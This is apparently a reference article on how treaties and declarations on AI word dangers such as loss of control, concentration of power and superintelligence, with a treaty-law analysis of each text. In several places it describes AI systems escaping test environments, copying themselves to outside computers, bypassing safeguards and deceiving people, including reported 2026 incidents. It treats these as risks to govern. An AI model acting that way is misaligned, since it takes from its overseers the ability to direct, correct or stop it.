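# Defining AI threats in international treaties and declarations

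## What work does a definition do in a treaty?

Governments have begun to include the dangers of artificial intelligence in international texts, most of which are not legally binding. Loss of control and concentration of power are two dangers that recur in the debate. Loss of control broadly means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. Concentration of power means that economic, political or military power gathers in a few hands through AI. Neither term has an agreed legal meaning, and the texts mostly leave both undefined.

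How precise a treaty's wording needs to be depends on what a government wants from the text. A vague term is enough to put a worry on the international agenda. To hold another government to a promise, however, the complaining state has to show that the promise covered the case at hand. Either the negotiators must settle what the words cover in advance, or an interpreter must do so later. Defining a term lets the negotiators do this, but it takes effort and sometimes prevents an agreement, since parties who would all have signed a treaty with a vague term may be unable to agree on a precise one.

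### Treaties and declarations

A treaty is a written agreement between states that binds them under international law. This definition comes from the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which sets rules for how states conclude, interpret and end treaties. It applies whether the document is called a convention, covenant, protocol, pact or something else. Much of the Convention restates custom that already bound states, as LegaCarta's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* explains, so its rules also matter for states that never joined it.

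A declaration is a joint statement, usually by states and sometimes by states and companies together, that expresses commitments without binding anyone in law. Department of Justice Canada, in its *Definitions*, says such documents have political or moral force. According to *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000), a disappointed state can make legal claims, start legal procedures and use legal remedies under a binding agreement. Under a non-binding one, it can still complain and apply political pressure, but it has no legal claim. Abbott and colleagues leave open whether this makes much difference to behaviour. They observe only that states frame their agreements with great care, which suggests that states believe it does.

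It is not always obvious whether a document is legally binding. In June 2026, *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements* (Fife, 2026) presented draft conclusions on this question from a committee of the International Law Commission, the UN's body of legal experts. Under the committee's approach, a document's status depends on the participants' common intention. A clause stating that the text is not binding is "normally sufficient" to show that intention, unless other provisions contradict it. A dispute settlement clause, for example, complicates the matter. If there is no such clause stating that the text is not binding, the reader weighs all the indications together, case by case. Abbott and colleagues had described a default in favour of binding force for significant agreements between states, but some members of the 2026 committee wanted no presumption either way.

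Wording a duty too vaguely can also put its legal force at risk. Abbott and colleagues cite a US State Department manual under which very general undertakings, with no criteria for performance, frequently reflect an intent not to be legally bound.

Declarations can also affect how a treaty is interpreted. Fife reports that some committee members pointed out that an agreement need not be binding to count as evidence of how the parties understand a treaty. If the parties to a future AI treaty issue a declaration on what one of its terms covers, a lawyer can cite it. But the committee's draft leaves out private entities, so it gives little guidance on statements that companies sign alongside governments.

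### Where the word stands in the text

A hypothetical treaty might say, "Parties shall prevent loss of control of advanced AI." The word "shall" marks this as an operative duty, meaning a provision that a party can keep or break. If the negotiators moved the phrase "loss of control" to the preamble, the opening passage where parties give their reasons, and wrote "Concerned about the risk of loss of control", there would be no duty for a party to break.

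The phrase could also appear in a definitions article, which sets what a term means throughout the treaty. Article 2 of the Vienna Convention, for example, gives nine definitions "for the purposes of the present Convention" and does not affect what the same words mean in a state's internal law. Such a definition creates no duty itself, but it widens or narrows every duty that uses the term. Finally, an annex holds material that is too long or too likely to change for the main text, such as lists and technical procedures, and parties often agree on a quicker way to amend it.

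Interpreters have to read a treaty's duties together with its preamble and annexes, so the wording of one part can affect the meaning of another. If the preamble mentions "irreversible loss of control", for example, a state could argue that a duty covers only irreversible cases.

### How an undefined word gets its meaning

No drafting removes the need for interpretation. Dörr and Schmalenbach's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (2012), a standard commentary, starts from the observation that every legal text leaves some doubt about its scope. Most cases before international courts involve treaty interpretation, according to a passage quoted in Pellet's *Canons of Interpretation under the Vienna Convention*. Articles 31 to 33 of the Vienna Convention set out how to interpret treaties.

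Article 31 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires interpreters to read a treaty in good faith, giving its terms their ordinary meaning in context and in the light of the treaty's object and purpose. The ordinary meaning of "loss of control" is too broad to help much, because people use the phrase both for a driver who skids for two seconds and for a government that has permanently lost a province. The treaty's object and purpose might help narrow it. A two-second skid seems too minor to count if the treaty exists to protect humanity from catastrophe, but it may be exactly what the parties had in mind if the treaty exists to make AI products safe.

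A treaty's context includes its text, agreements that all the parties made in connection with its conclusion, and statements by one or several parties that the others accepted as related to the treaty. If a delegation reads its own understanding of "loss of control" into the record and other parties protest, that statement is unlikely to count as context.

An interpreter must also take into account any later agreement between the parties on the treaty's meaning, and any "subsequent practice", which is later conduct that establishes their agreement about it. Suppose that for ten years every party reports to the others each time an AI agent escapes its test environment, and files the reports under the loss-of-control article. That would be good evidence that "loss of control" covers such escapes. If only one group of parties did this, it would not be good evidence, because it would not show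 that the parties as a whole agreed. The interpreter also considers other rules of international law that apply between the parties.

Article 31 also allows a term to have a special meaning if someone establishes that the parties intended it. This matters for AI because engineers use ordinary words in technical senses. A state that wants "control" read in the engineers' sense has to show that the negotiators meant it that way, and a definitions article is the simplest way to do so.

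Under Article 32, drafting history is a supplementary means of interpretation. An interpreter may use the preparatory work and the circumstances of a treaty's conclusion to confirm a meaning already reached, but may use them to determine the meaning only if the ordinary method leaves the term ambiguous or obscure, or leads to a manifestly absurd or unreasonable result. "Loss of control" would very likely meet that condition, so the negotiating record could strongly influence how an AI treaty with undefined terms is interpreted.

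Under Article 33, when a treaty has authentic versions in several languages, each has equal authority unless the parties agree otherwise, and the terms are presumed to mean the same in all of them. If the ordinary method of interpretation doesn't resolve a difference, the interpreter adopts the meaning that best reconciles the versions, given the treaty's object and purpose. Such differences are routine. Fife reports, for example, that the 2026 committee kept the English heading "Scope and purpose" where the single word "objet" was enough in French. The word "control" is more likely to cause trouble, because the French "contrôle" can mean checking or inspection as well as mastery.

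These rules govern how to read a term, but nothing in the three articles appoints anyone to interpret it. Courts and agencies with authority to interpret the law are less common internationally than domestically, and Abbott and colleagues conclude that, in practice, the states governed by a vague norm usually interpret it themselves. No central legislature can overturn a self-serving reading. This is the main reason an undefined term in a treaty differs from one in a national statute.

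### Five ways to handle a term

Drafters have roughly five options, which they can combine. The wording in the table is invented and makes no claim to be good.

| Option | How it might look | Who settles a doubtful case |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the term undefined | "Parties shall prevent loss of control of advanced AI." | Whoever interprets the treaty, after the event |
| General purpose criterion | "Loss of control means any operation of an AI system outside human direction, except in contained tests for protective research." | An interpreter who looks at what the activity was for |
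| List of cases | "Loss of control means that a system copies itself to outside computers or disables its own shutdown." | The negotiators, in advance, for the cases on the list |
| Threshold | "Loss of control means that the operator cannot stop the system within 60 minutes." | The negotiators, in advance; afterwards somebody measures |
| Delegation | "Loss of control has the meaning given in Annex A, which the Conference of the Parties may amend." | The body with power over the annex, as often as it meets |

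A treaty may leave a term undefined because the drafters could not foresee the cases it would cover, or because they foresaw them and disagreed. The text alone does not show which. Leaving wording open on purpose, so that parties who disagree can all sign, is called constructive ambiguity. Abbott and colleagues regard imprecision in treaties as generally a deliberate choice, given domestic and international politics, rather than a drafting failure. *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (Abbott and Snidal, 2000) likewise finds that states, firms and activists often prefer softer arrangements, including less precise ones. A constructively ambiguous term postpones the disagreement until the first hard case arises.

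The ban on chemical weapons uses a general purpose criterion, which covers everything except what people hold or do for permitted purposes. Such a criterion covers new techniques without amendment, but purposes are hard to observe from outside. A laboratory that builds something dangerous can usually claim a legitimate purpose.

Lists and thresholds let a reader decide most cases in advance. But a list misses whatever its drafters did not think of, and a threshold needs something to measure. Where nobody can measure the danger itself, drafters substitute a measurable proxy, such as the amount of computation used to train a model. That proxy can become a worse measure of the danger as the technology changes.

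Delegation keeps the detail up to date, but it requires states to trust the body that writes it. States that distrust the body tend to ask for precision instead. At the 1998 Rome conference on the International Criminal Court, the United States pressed for "clear, precise, and specific definitions of each offense" because it wanted to avoid a broad grant of authority, according to Abbott and colleagues. *The Concept of International Delegation* makes the general point that high precision can be a sign of low delegation. A vague term leaves states less freedom when a strong court can rule on its meaning than when no court can.

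### Precision, rules and standards

Abbott and colleagues measure legalization, their word for how law-like an international arrangement is, by its precision, obligation and delegation. Precision is how unambiguously a rule defines the conduct it requires, permits or forbids. Obligation is how far a commitment legally binds, and delegation is how much authority third parties have to interpret and apply the rules. The three vary independently. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer and its 1987 Montreal Protocol were both binding and involved little delegation, but the convention was general and the protocol was precise. The 1975 Helsinki Final Act was fairly precise and explicitly not binding. Europe's original competition rules were binding and for the most part imprecise, but a court and a commission interpreted and applied them, building up a detailed body of law over the years.

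An AI treaty can therefore be vague and an AI declaration detailed. A more precise rule is also not necessarily stricter. Abbott and colleagues borrow the example of drivers who normally go 50 miles per hour. A limit of 55 would not slow them down, but a rule to "drive slowly" might bring them down to 40, if that is how they understand it.

Legal theorists describe much the same choice as one between rules and standards. "Do not drive faster than 50 miles per hour" is a rule, and "Do not drive recklessly" is a standard. Kaplow (1992) argues in *Rules Versus Standards* that the difference is timing. Lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, and an adjudicator gives a standard its content afterwards. Kaplow (2012) stresses in *General Characteristics of Rules* that the law's level of detail is a separate question. A rule can be crude, and an adjudicator can draw fine distinctions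 when applying a standard.

Kaplow's argument is about cost. Rules cost more to draft, because somebody has to investigate and decide the cases in advance. Standards cost more to apply, because everybody who acts under them, and every adjudicator, has to do some of that work again. Write *D* for the extra cost of drafting a rule, *a* for the extra cost of applying a standard once, and *n* for the number of applications. The rule is cheaper overall when

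*n* × *a* > *D*, that is, when *n* > *D* / *a*.

If drafting the rule takes 200 more days of expert work than drafting the standard, and applying the standard takes 4 more days each time than applying the rule, the rule saves work overall after 50 applications. Rules therefore suit situations that recur often, while standards suit rare and varied ones.

On Kaplow's argument, drafting a full rule for a catastrophic loss of control of AI looks wasteful, because the event would be rare and might never happen. But he counts each decision by somebody trying to comply as an "application", and developers make decisions about training and releasing models all the time. By that measure, routine precautions are good candidates for rules.

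People are more likely to act on content they can easily look up beforehand than on content an adjudicator will supply later, and where the harm might be irreversible, this probably matters more than the number of cases. Kaplow's comparison also assumes that an adjudicator will eventually fill in the standard. Without one, a treaty standard may never acquire any shared content.

### One sentence, word by word

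Violating the example provision, "Parties shall prevent loss of control of advanced AI", could have serious legal consequences. Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention, violating a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose is a material breach, and a state specially affected by such a breach may invoke it to suspend the treaty between itself and the offender. This provision would almost certainly be essential to a treaty about AI risk. Before anyone could allege a breach, they would have to settle the following questions.

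- "Parties". States sign, but companies build most of the systems. Is a state answerable for every developer on its territory, for its own companies' data centres abroad, or only for government projects? A state outside the treaty owes nothing under it without its consent.
- "Prevent". This could be a duty of result, which a state breaks whenever the event happens, or a duty to take reasonable care, which it can fulfil even though the event happens. Lawyers discuss the second kind under the name of due diligence, and the subject is unfinished: the International Law Commission's *Seventy-seventh Session (2026)*, a list of documents, includes a first report on it by Penelope Ridings.
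- "Loss". It may have to be permanent, or a few minutes may be enough. There is also the system that was never under reliable control to begin with, so that nobody lost anything.
- "Control". Somebody must say whose control counts. If thieves steal a model and run it competently, the developer has lost control and human beings have not.
- "Advanced". Advanced compared with what, and at what date? A system at the frontier when the parties sign may be ordinary three years later.
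- "AI". The word might refer to a trained model, to a product built around it, or to a thousand copies acting together.

Suppose a company in state A tests a software agent. The agent escapes its test environment and runs for two days on rented computers in state B before staff shut it down. Nobody is hurt, but B alleges a breach.

If "prevent" means a duty of result and a temporary loss counts, A has broken the treaty however careful it was. If "prevent" means reasonable care, the two days hardly matter, and the dispute is about A's licensing rules and inspections, which B may know very little about. If "loss" has to be irreversible, A has not broken the treaty. Even an excellent definition of "advanced AI" would settle only whether the sentence covers the agent, not which of these readings is right. The irreversible reading also creates a problem for B and everyone else, because a state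 could be in breach for failing to prevent a loss only once the loss was irreversible, when a legal claim would be of very little use.

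## How do international texts on AI name its dangers today?

Since 2023, governments have issued a series of declarations on AI, most of them at AI summits, along with several UN General Assembly resolutions and a few understandings between the United States and China. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, has drafted one treaty on AI. No treaty yet contains a sentence like "Parties shall prevent loss of control of advanced AI".

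The two newest multilateral texts date from autumn 2026. Leaders of 20 states and the President of the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), here called "the September Call". On 9 November, a smaller group of governments and several AI companies signed the Paris Call. Its full English text appears in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

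| Text | Legal status | Words for the danger | Defined? | Duty or trigger | Who signed, who did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Declaration | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" | No | Keep up a dialogue and study the risks | 28 states, including the US and China, and the EU |
| UN General Assembly resolution 78/265, March 2024 | Recommendation | Lack of "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI | Only the scope: non-military AI | States should encourage safeguards | Adopted without a vote |
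| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | Declaration | Capability to "evade human oversight" | Partly, through examples | Work towards shared risk thresholds | 27 states and the EU; not China |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul, May 2024 | Company pledge | "Severe risks" | Each company sets its own thresholds | Do not develop or deploy a model whose risks stay above them | 16 companies at launch |
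| Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI, September 2024 | Treaty; takes effect after five ratifications | Risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law | "AI system" is defined; loss of control does not appear | Assess and reduce risks; consider bans on some uses | Signatories include the US, UK and EU; not China |
| US and Chinese statements, Lima, November 2024 | Political statements | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | No | Affirms the need for it | US and China |
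| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | Declaration | "Market concentration" | No | Avoid it while promoting innovation | About 60 states, including China and India; not the US or UK |
| New Delhi summit declaration, February 2026 | Declaration | Security and trustworthiness in general | No | Voluntary cooperation | More than 80 states, including the US and China |
| September Call, 21 September 2026 | Declaration | AI outside "human direction, oversight and control" | No | Explore an institution that convenes states at "capability thresholds" | 20 states and the European Commission; not the US, China, UK, France, India or Japan |
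| US and Chinese summit accounts, September 2026 | Political statements | "Risks" and "incidents" of "super intelligence" (US) or AI (China) | No | Hold a dialogue and open an incident channel | US and China, in different words |
| Paris Call, 9 November 2026 | Declaration | "Loss of control"; "AI control incidents" | No | Evaluate the risk; developers build shutdown mechanisms | 9 states and 9 companies on the Dutch list; not the US or China |
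| Shenzhen understanding, November 2026 | Oral; no agreed text | AI making military decisions without humans | No | Keep humans involved | The US described it; China's written account omits it |

Every text in the table that mentions loss of control, or something close to it, is non-binding, and the only treaty does not mention it. The texts with the widest membership also have the most general wording. The United States and China both signed at Bletchley and New Delhi, but neither signed the September Call or the Paris Call.

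### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The Bletchley Declaration, issued at the first AI summit, which the British government hosted, refers to "unintended issues of control". This phrase covers only some of the ways people can lose control of AI. The word "unintended" excludes cases where someone deliberately sets a system loose, and the reference to "alignment with human intent" points to one cause, a system that pursues something other than what people meant it to. If thieves copied a well-aligned model, its developer would lose control of it, but the phrase would not cover that case.

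The Bletchley Declaration describes "frontier" AI as highly capable general-purpose models, and some narrower ones, that match or exceed the capabilities of "today's most advanced models". The description now covers many ordinary products if "today" means November 2023, but only the newest models if it means the time of reading. A declaration can leave this open, but in a treaty the choice would decide which companies have duties.

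Six months later, ministers in Seoul came closest to a definition. They wrote that severe risks could arise from a system's ability or tendency to evade human oversight, and they gave examples: bypassing safeguards, manipulating or deceiving people, and copying and adapting itself without explicit human approval. An engineer can test for most of these. The statement loosely follows the "list of cases" option, but the ministers offered the items as illustrations and attached no duty to them. They also agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe risk, with proposals due before the next summit, in Paris.

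The companies at Seoul went further in one respect. In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, they promised to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below them. This promise requires specific action under a defined condition, but each company sets its own thresholds. A later section covers how they kept the promise.

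The Paris summit of February 2025 produced no shared thresholds. Its statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI turned to access, jobs, energy use and innovation. It is the only summit text in the table to name a form of concentration of power, the other danger in this reference, but it names only market concentration. That phrase would not cover a government or an army that used AI to escape the control of courts and parliament. The New Delhi declaration a year later kept the emphasis on wide access and economic benefit, treated safety mainly as a matter of secure and trustworthy systems, and relied on voluntary initiatives.

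Between 2024 and early 2026, the wording became less specific about control while the number of signatories grew. This does not establish that vaguer wording led more countries to sign, because the hosts also changed the subject of the summits, and the US government changed in January 2025.

### What the treaty and the UN resolutions cover

The Council of Europe opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law for signature in September 2024. States outside Europe may join, and the United States, Israel, Canada and Japan have signed. The main duties take effect about three months after five signatories, including at least three members of the Council of Europe, have ratified the convention. It then binds only those that have ratified it, and the Council's treaty office keeps the list.

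The convention defines an "artificial intelligence system" as essentially a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. This broad definition includes a program that ranks job applicants. The parties must take measures so that activities involving such systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also try to ensure that nobody uses AI to undermine democratic institutions, including the separation of powers. A lawyer worried about concentration of power could base an argument on that last duty.

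For loss of control, the convention's exclusions matter more than its duties. It doesn't apply to national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests. It also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. In the earlier example of the escaped agent, the complaining state would first have to show that the test had the potential to interfere with one of these, which would be difficult if the agent only used up computing time.

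General Assembly resolutions are recommendations and aren't binding. Resolution 78/265, which the United States proposed, uses the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI and covers only the non-military domain; separate resolutions cover military AI. The phrase describes a goal, so readers have to infer that the dangers are failures to reach it. In July 2024 the Assembly adopted a Chinese proposal on building AI capacity in poorer countries. In August 2025 it set up a scientific panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, both also limited to non-military AI. The panel can describe dangers, and its reports may eventually provide a shared vocabulary, but states don't have to adopt it.

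### "Human direction, oversight and control"

The September Call followed a summer in which, according to its signatories, AI systems had bypassed testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. Its central sentence is "AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control." No definition follows, and the sentence is harder to apply than it seems.

The requirement that AI "must remain" under human direction, oversight and control doesn't specify who is responsible, unlike a clause beginning "Parties shall". It covers all AI, although the title and the statement of risk concern frontier models. The three terms also overlap but differ in meaning. If a company tells an agent to fix faults in its software overnight and nobody watches until morning, the agent is under human direction because someone gave it the task, but it is not under much oversight. Whether it is under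 control depends on whether control means only that the company could have stopped it, or also that someone would have noticed the need to. If "and" means that all three conditions must hold at every moment, a good deal of ordinary automation already violates the requirement, but if one person's general responsibility for the agent is enough, the requirement excludes very little.

The word "remain" is also awkward because it implies that AI is under human control now, yet a few lines earlier the September Call lists systems that got past their safeguards. Either the signatories did not think those systems had left human control, or they used the word figuratively. If the sentence were in a treaty, a court would have to decide which.

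The thresholds appear in the last of three requests. The signatories ask UN member states to build on existing mechanisms and to "explore creating" a new international body that would write standards, make verification possible and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed." Before such a meeting could happen, states would have to explore the idea, agree on it, create the body and give it that power. Somebody would also have to choose the capabilities, set the thresholds and measure the models. The request doesn't cover what the states must do once they meet.

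Even with those gaps filled, the threshold would measure a system's abilities, whereas the central sentence is about whether people control the system. A model capable of serious cyberattacks could be held securely in a laboratory, while a much weaker one could escape because someone configured a server badly. Drafters may have good reason to use capability as a proxy, because a meeting held after control has failed may come too late. But they need to say that it is a proxy, or an interpreter may take the threshold as evidence of what "control" means.

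The other two requests are somewhat more concrete. One is for companies to develop safety protocols with "mandatory" testing before deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access. The other is for governments to coordinate standards and share reports of "serious safety incidents". No company signed, so the first request is addressed only to non-signatories, and testing becomes mandatory only when somebody with authority requires it. The closest the signatories come to addressing concentration of power is a warning against widening the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits.

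### Loss of control and shutdown in the Paris Call

Seven weeks later, the Paris Call explicitly named loss of control. In it, policy makers, researchers and developers commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. The framework's tools should focus on dangerous misuse, including in cyber operations and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on "risks arising from growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control."

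The text therefore lists loss of control as something to evaluate, and its signatories did not promise to prevent it. The placement of the phrase narrows its meaning slightly, because it appears among risks that arise from a model's autonomy or misalignment. Theft would be hard to fit under that description, as it would under the Bletchley Declaration. The text does not narrow the meaning further, so the evaluators who write the framework will have to decide what they are testing for ([What would count as loss of control?] covers the technical candidates).

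The promise about shutdown is firmer. In the version published by the Dutch government, developers commit to build fail-safe mechanisms that can "shut down model operations within their control". The commitment also covers training and internal use, which is a real advance because several of the 2026 incidents happened before public release.

On the natural reading, the words "within their control" limit which operations a developer must be able to stop. They cover a model running in the developer's own data centre, but mostly not copies of an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download) that other people run. They may also exclude a copy that has moved itself to a stranger's computer, in which case the commitment would be weakest in the situation people have in mind when they talk about loss of control. A developer could fairly answer that nobody can promise to switch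 off what they can't reach. A drafter who wanted to cover escaped copies would need a different duty, such as preventing the escape or helping to find the copies.

The examples in brackets, "restrictions, pauses or shutdowns", loosen the promise further. If restricting a model counts as shutting it down, a developer could comply without being able to turn anything off. The promise also includes no time limit, no test that the mechanism works and no condition under which the developer must use it.

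The word appears a third time in the part on reporting, where the signatories "recognize the value" of sharing information on serious cyber incidents, "AI control incidents" and "other material precursor signals of serious harm". The word "other" suggests that a control incident counts as a warning sign even if it has hurt nobody, which would include the escaped agent. But recognising the value of sharing information is weaker than committing to share it. The same sentence also mentions aligning on a classification of incidents, which does not exist yet.

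Elsewhere the signatories leave the question to "competent national authorities", promising strict compliance with the safety standards those authorities establish or recognise. What the promise requires therefore depends on the country, and a developer has nothing to comply with where the authority has set no standard.

Governments also published different versions of the call. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), from the office of the French president, and the Dutch version both include verification among the areas where results are urgent. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) includes only transparency, incident reporting and risk management among those areas. The Dutch version lists nine states as signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United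 Kingdom. The Canadian version leaves out Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, but adds the Japanese company Sakana AI and four civil society signatories. The Canadian page says the statement is open to new endorsements and still being updated, so timing may explain the different signatories, and perhaps the omission of verification too.

This is untidy and mostly harmless in a declaration, but it would be serious in a treaty, where a complaining state may rely on the word "verification". Treaty-makers avoid the problem by fixing one authentic text and giving it to a depositary, an office that keeps the original and records who has joined.

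Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI are on both company lists, while Google, Meta, xAI and every Chinese developer are on neither. Five of the nine states had also signed the September Call. Neither Call has a clause on its legal status, and the International Law Commission's approach, as Fife reports it, is then to weigh all the indications. Both are open to later endorsements, neither provides for ratification, and companies signed one of them directly. Almost all the indications suggest that the Calls are declarations, although the Paris text repeatedly uses the word "commit".

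### The United States and China

The United States and China, which have the most advanced AI industries, have mostly kept to short statements of their own. At a meeting in Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their published accounts. Like all the others, the statement leaves "human control" undefined, but this matters less because it covers only one kind of decision. A head of state normally makes that decision, and most people can recognise a case in which a machine has made it instead. It is less clear whether humans are in control when, for example, a president acts within minutes on a false warning from an AI system.

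The Trump administration began again with a general dialogue on AI, which the US and China agreed to hold after the Beijing summit of May 2026 (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). The talks gained a second name with the September state visit to Washington. According to the White House fact sheet, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), the two leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" rather than "artificial intelligence" for "the applicable emerging technologies". The fact sheet sets up a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents". It gives no test for which technologies are applicable and, as Stan (2026) notes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, does not define an incident.

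China described the agreement on the term differently. Mint's *US-China AI hotline* quotes its foreign ministry as saying that it attached importance to the US position and "respects the US side's wording". The ministry kept using "artificial intelligence" and added that all parties could seek consensus as the technology develops. President Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the new name, but NDTV Profit's *China-US AI Talks* notes that China has not explicitly confirmed this. Respecting another government's wording falls short of adopting it, so an interpreter could not rely on these statements as evidence that the parties agreed on a term.

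The pattern also appears outside AI. At the Beijing summit, the same two governments agreed on a relationship of "strategic stability". In *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, Liu (2026) compared their accounts and found that they meant different things by the term. Liu calls the result "a mutually useful ambiguity".

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The three public accounts of what they agreed about AI differ.

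- The Chinese written account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has Xi saying that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". This covers all AI, but it reports what one leader urged, and it contains nothing on military decisions.
- Trump told reporters the next day that he and Xi would do "some joint guardrails". He gave no details of their content or timing, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).
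- Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. The US government broadcaster VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks includes this.

Bessent's version is the most specific, but even he described its scope in different ways. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". He added that SI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that no "major military operation" should start without a human involved.

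A warship's defences may automatically shoot down an incoming missile within seconds. The first wording seems to require a human for this because it is a military decision, but the last wording doesn't because it is probably not a major operation. "Involved" is also weaker than "control", the word used in 2024. An officer who approves a machine's list of a hundred targets in one minute is involved in the decision, but whether he controls it is debatable.

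The Shenzhen understanding could be legally binding even without a text. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties covers only written agreements, but it expressly leaves open that unwritten ones may bind. A state that wanted to rely on the understanding would have difficulty proving that both leaders meant to create an obligation, and what that obligation was. At present, its evidence would be one minister's interview, against a written account that omits the subject.

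### Two meanings of "superintelligence"

In technical debate, superintelligence means AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. People who use the word this way usually doubt that such a system exists yet, and many want governments to stop anyone from building it. Since 2026 the US administration has used the same word for AI in general. According to The Korea Times in *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), Trump said he made the change because "artificial" makes the intelligence sound "fake", and that all US documents will use the new term. He does not seem to have had the narrower technical meaning in mind.

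Spelling does not reliably distinguish the two meanings of "superintelligence". The term is two words in the fact sheet and usually one in the technical literature, but VOA's article also uses one word when it describes Trump's policy. The article explains "SI" as what people commonly call AI, then quotes Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, on systems "1000x smarter" than humans, and Yassamin Ansari, a member of Congress who wants to "ban artificial superintelligence". Trump, meanwhile, promises to oppose anything that would "control or stifle" superintelligence. Ansari is talking about a kind of system that developers might build, whereas Trump's promise extends to every chatbot on the market.

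In a treaty the effect would depend on the duty attached to the word. The provisions below are invented.

| Provision | If the word means all AI | If it means AI far beyond humans |
|---|---|---|
| "Parties shall exchange views on superintelligence." | Works well; anything is open for discussion | Works, but leaves out today's systems |
| "Parties shall report superintelligence incidents." | Every faulty chatbot is reportable | There may be nothing to report until it is too late |
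| "Parties shall not develop superintelligence." | Bans spam filters and translation software | Bans what the advocates of a ban had in mind |

The broad meaning does little harm to a dialogue and may help it, since two governments can discuss present-day incidents without first agreeing on whether any system is superintelligent. It is a much bigger problem for a prohibition. If the word had only the broad meaning, states would never agree to the third provision, since no government would sign a ban on all AI. Because the word is used with both meanings, states could sign the provision and later disagree about what they had banned.

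Reading "superintelligence" so broadly that a treaty bans spam filters would be manifestly absurd, so Article 32 of the Vienna Convention would let an interpreter consult the negotiating record, which might show that everyone had the narrow sense in mind. But ruling out the absurd reading would still leave more than one. A state could propose a middle meaning, such as the most capable models of the day, and cite years of official American documents in which the word covers existing systems. Until recently, a lawyer could have presented the narrow sense as the word's ordinary meaning. Now the state that wants the narrow sense may have to prove it as a special meaning under Article 31.

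If the Chinese version of a treaty used *rengong zhineng*, the usual term for artificial intelligence, where the English had "super intelligence", the presumption that both versions mean the same would favour the broad reading. Using *chaoji zhineng*, literally "super intelligence", would favour the narrow reading, unless China had by then adopted the American usage. So a government that wants to regulate superintelligence in the narrow sense can no longer rely on the word in either language. It would need a definitions article describing the systems it means, or it could drop the word.

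## What would count as loss of control?

Drafters have more existing wording to draw on for defining loss of control than for defining superintelligence. Scientists, legislators and research groups have written definitions, but these differ on basic points. Under some definitions, people lost control of AI systems several times in the summer of 2026, while under others this has never happened.

Definitions of loss of control differ mostly in whether they require an outcome (nobody can regain control), an event (a system acts outside its authorisation), a capability (a system could evade control) or a missing safeguard (people cannot reliably direct or stop the system). The choice also affects who has to judge whether control has been lost, and how early.

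| Deciding fact | Who judges first | When | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | The people trying to regain control, then governments | After their attempts have failed or become very expensive | Failed shutdowns, surviving copies, cost estimates |
| Event | The operator | Days or weeks after the act | A record of what the system was allowed to do, and logs of what it did |
| Capability | The developer or an outside evaluator | During training or before release | Test results |
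| Missing safeguard | The developer's engineers or an inspector | At any time | Shutdown drills, monitoring records |

### Control that nobody can regain

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, defines loss of control by its outcome: general-purpose AI escapes "anyone's control," and regaining control would be "either extremely costly or impossible." The 2025 edition instead used the phrase "no clear path to regaining control." In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, a report from the research group Apollo, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) pointed out that this phrase left it unclear whether a possible but very costly recovery counted. Under the new wording it does, but a treaty drafter now has to say what "extremely costly" means, and for whom. Switching off a cloud provider's data centres for a week might ruin the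 provider but barely affect a national budget.

If loss of control means that an AI system is outside "anyone's" control, the term excludes most thefts of models, because the thieves then have control. A treaty that used this definition would need separate wording for stolen models.

"Impossible" is also hard to prove early enough to be useful. Engineers who have failed for a week to remove every copy of a system can't show that they will fail next week, and the state responsible for the system can always reply that recovery is under way. The definition therefore works best for duties that begin once an emergency is obvious. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts it for that purpose, arguing that catastrophic cases need a different response from merely worrying ones, and bases its planning on the difference between "extremely costly" and "impossible". It adds that an impossible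 recovery would not always mean extinction, since people might survive indefinitely in a world where they no longer mattered much.

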